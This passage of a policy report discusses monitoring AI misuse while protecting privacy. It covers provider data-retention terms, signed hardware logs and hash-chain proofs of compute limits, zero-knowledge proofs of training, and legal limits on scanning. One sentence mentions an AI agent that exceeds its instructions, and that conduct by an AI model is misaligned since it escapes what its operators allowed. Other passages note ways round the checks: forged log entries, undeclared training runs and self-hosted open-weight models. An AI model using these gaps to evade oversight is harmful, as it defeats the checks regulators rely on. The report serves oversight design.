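| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (public beta) | In the customer's cloud storage | Automated software only |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | Automated software, which sends OpenAI a limited signal |
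| Google Cloud's most advanced models | In Google's logs | Automated software, then authorised staff if it flags a prompt |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's documentation, which warns that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some features.

A report to the customer's security team is useful when the culprit is a dishonest employee, a hacker with a stolen password or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It is much less useful when the culprit is the customer, since a fraud group's security team would be unlikely to act on it. In that case, some signal has to reach the provider, as OpenAI intends. Providers can also limit who gets these terms. Anthropic offers its system only to eligible organisations, and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

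### Proving compute use without revealing the model

A regulator that enforces a compute limit needs far less information than a provider looking for fraud. Lu recommends technology that would show regulators only whether a customer is complying. This includes software on the chip that records how much compute a customer used and where.

An attested log, a record signed by the hardware, is one way to monitor use without exposing private data. Every hour, a protected part of the chip would record how many operations the chip had performed, add a fingerprint of the previous entry and sign the result. If Tarn Analytics, the invented company that rented 5,000 chips, changed or removed an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. The regulator could add up the entries without seeing Tarn's model or data. At 200 bytes an entry, the log for all 5,000 chips over 100 days would need only 2.4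 GB.

Tarn might want to hide even the total, because a rival could use it to estimate the size of the model. It can prove that it stayed within a limit without revealing the total. The method uses a hash, a calculation that turns any input into a fingerprint and cannot be reversed. Suppose one unit is 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 10 units and the meter can count up to 20. Tarn has used 7 units, so the meter has 13 left.

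1. The meter picks a long random number and hashes it 13 times, once for each unused unit. It signs the final result and gives Tarn both the random number and the signed result.
2. Tarn hashes the random number 3 times and sends the outcome to the regulator with the signed result.
3. The regulator hashes what it received another 10 times and gets the signed result. At least 10 of the 20 units must therefore be unused, so Tarn used no more than 10.

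The regulator can't tell that Tarn hashed the number 3 times, because a hashed number looks as random as the original. If Tarn had used 12 units, the meter would have hashed the number only 8 times. Tarn would then need a value from two steps before the start of the chain, which it has no way to calculate.

This is a simple relative of a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the regulator has to trust the meter, but a full zero-knowledge proof of training would remove that need. The developer would publish a fingerprint of the finished weights and prove that a training run of the permitted size had produced them, while keeping the weights and the data secret. In principle, a developer could also prove that its training data contained none of the virus sequences on a regulator's list, which cannot be shown by measuring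 compute.

Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system for proving that a developer trained a neural network correctly. For an image model with ten million weights, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures, and the proof took a fraction of a second to check. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A language model with 70 billion weights is 7,000 times larger and learns from far more data at each step, so the method would be impractical for it even if it became a thousand times faster. Proving that a finished model produced a given output is easier. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, also from 2024, did this for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

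Attested logs are much closer to practical use, because signing a record takes almost no computation and enclaves already produce signed statements about their software. But current chips keep no sealed record of their use, and an attacker who stole a signing key could forge entries.

Neither method detects an undeclared training run. Tarn could prove that one run stayed below the limit while training a larger model on other chips. The regulator would still have to check that the logs account for all of Tarn's chips, perhaps using power readings that reveal no content.

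### Keeping a monitor to its purpose

Software that can find spammers can also find other people. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used a model to pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio on them to look for harm. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which breaks Anthropic's rules but is usually legal. This use of the tool was defensible, but a state agency could search for dissidents the same way by changing little more than what the software is told to look for.

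de Mello Barreto suggests several legal limits. Software would scan only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk, and would have to delete their records after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved them. The police could not use the records for lesser crimes that they happened to discover. Independent boards would check whether monitoring was spreading to new subjects, and people whose data someone had misused could sue.

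Deletion is probably the most reliable of these, since nobody can search records that no longer exist. But an investigator who learns of an attack after six weeks will find nothing in a 30-day log. A warrant requirement depends on the courts, which disagree about material that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. As Lu explains, two federal appeals courts have held that officials should not have opened such material without a warrant, and two others have allowed it. The question will matter more as providers promise that only software will examine their customers' conversations.

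An audit gives assurance only about the uses it covers. The Imperial team examined clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, and Anthropic states that its privacy standard for those releases does not apply to its own internal use of the tool. The safety runs, which can identify specific accounts, therefore need a separate audit.

Enclaves could enforce some of these limits technically. A provider could run its monitoring software in an enclave and let customers verify the software's fingerprint. Adding a new subject to the search would change the fingerprint and alert them. Publishing the software would show misusers what to avoid, so an independent auditor could instead inspect it in confidence and publish only the approved fingerprint, although customers would then have to trust the auditor.

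### Models that nobody else runs

A service can monitor only the people who use it. The fraud group can avoid all these checks by running an open-weight model on its own eight chips. De Mello Barreto wants companies to share reports of misuse through a central body, because a user banned by one provider can move to another. Sharing reports would make it harder to move between hosted models, but would not stop anyone from running a model on their own hardware.

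Honest customers are leaving too. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) reports that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Stricter record-keeping by providers could speed this up, since organisations with the most sensitive data have the most reason to leave.
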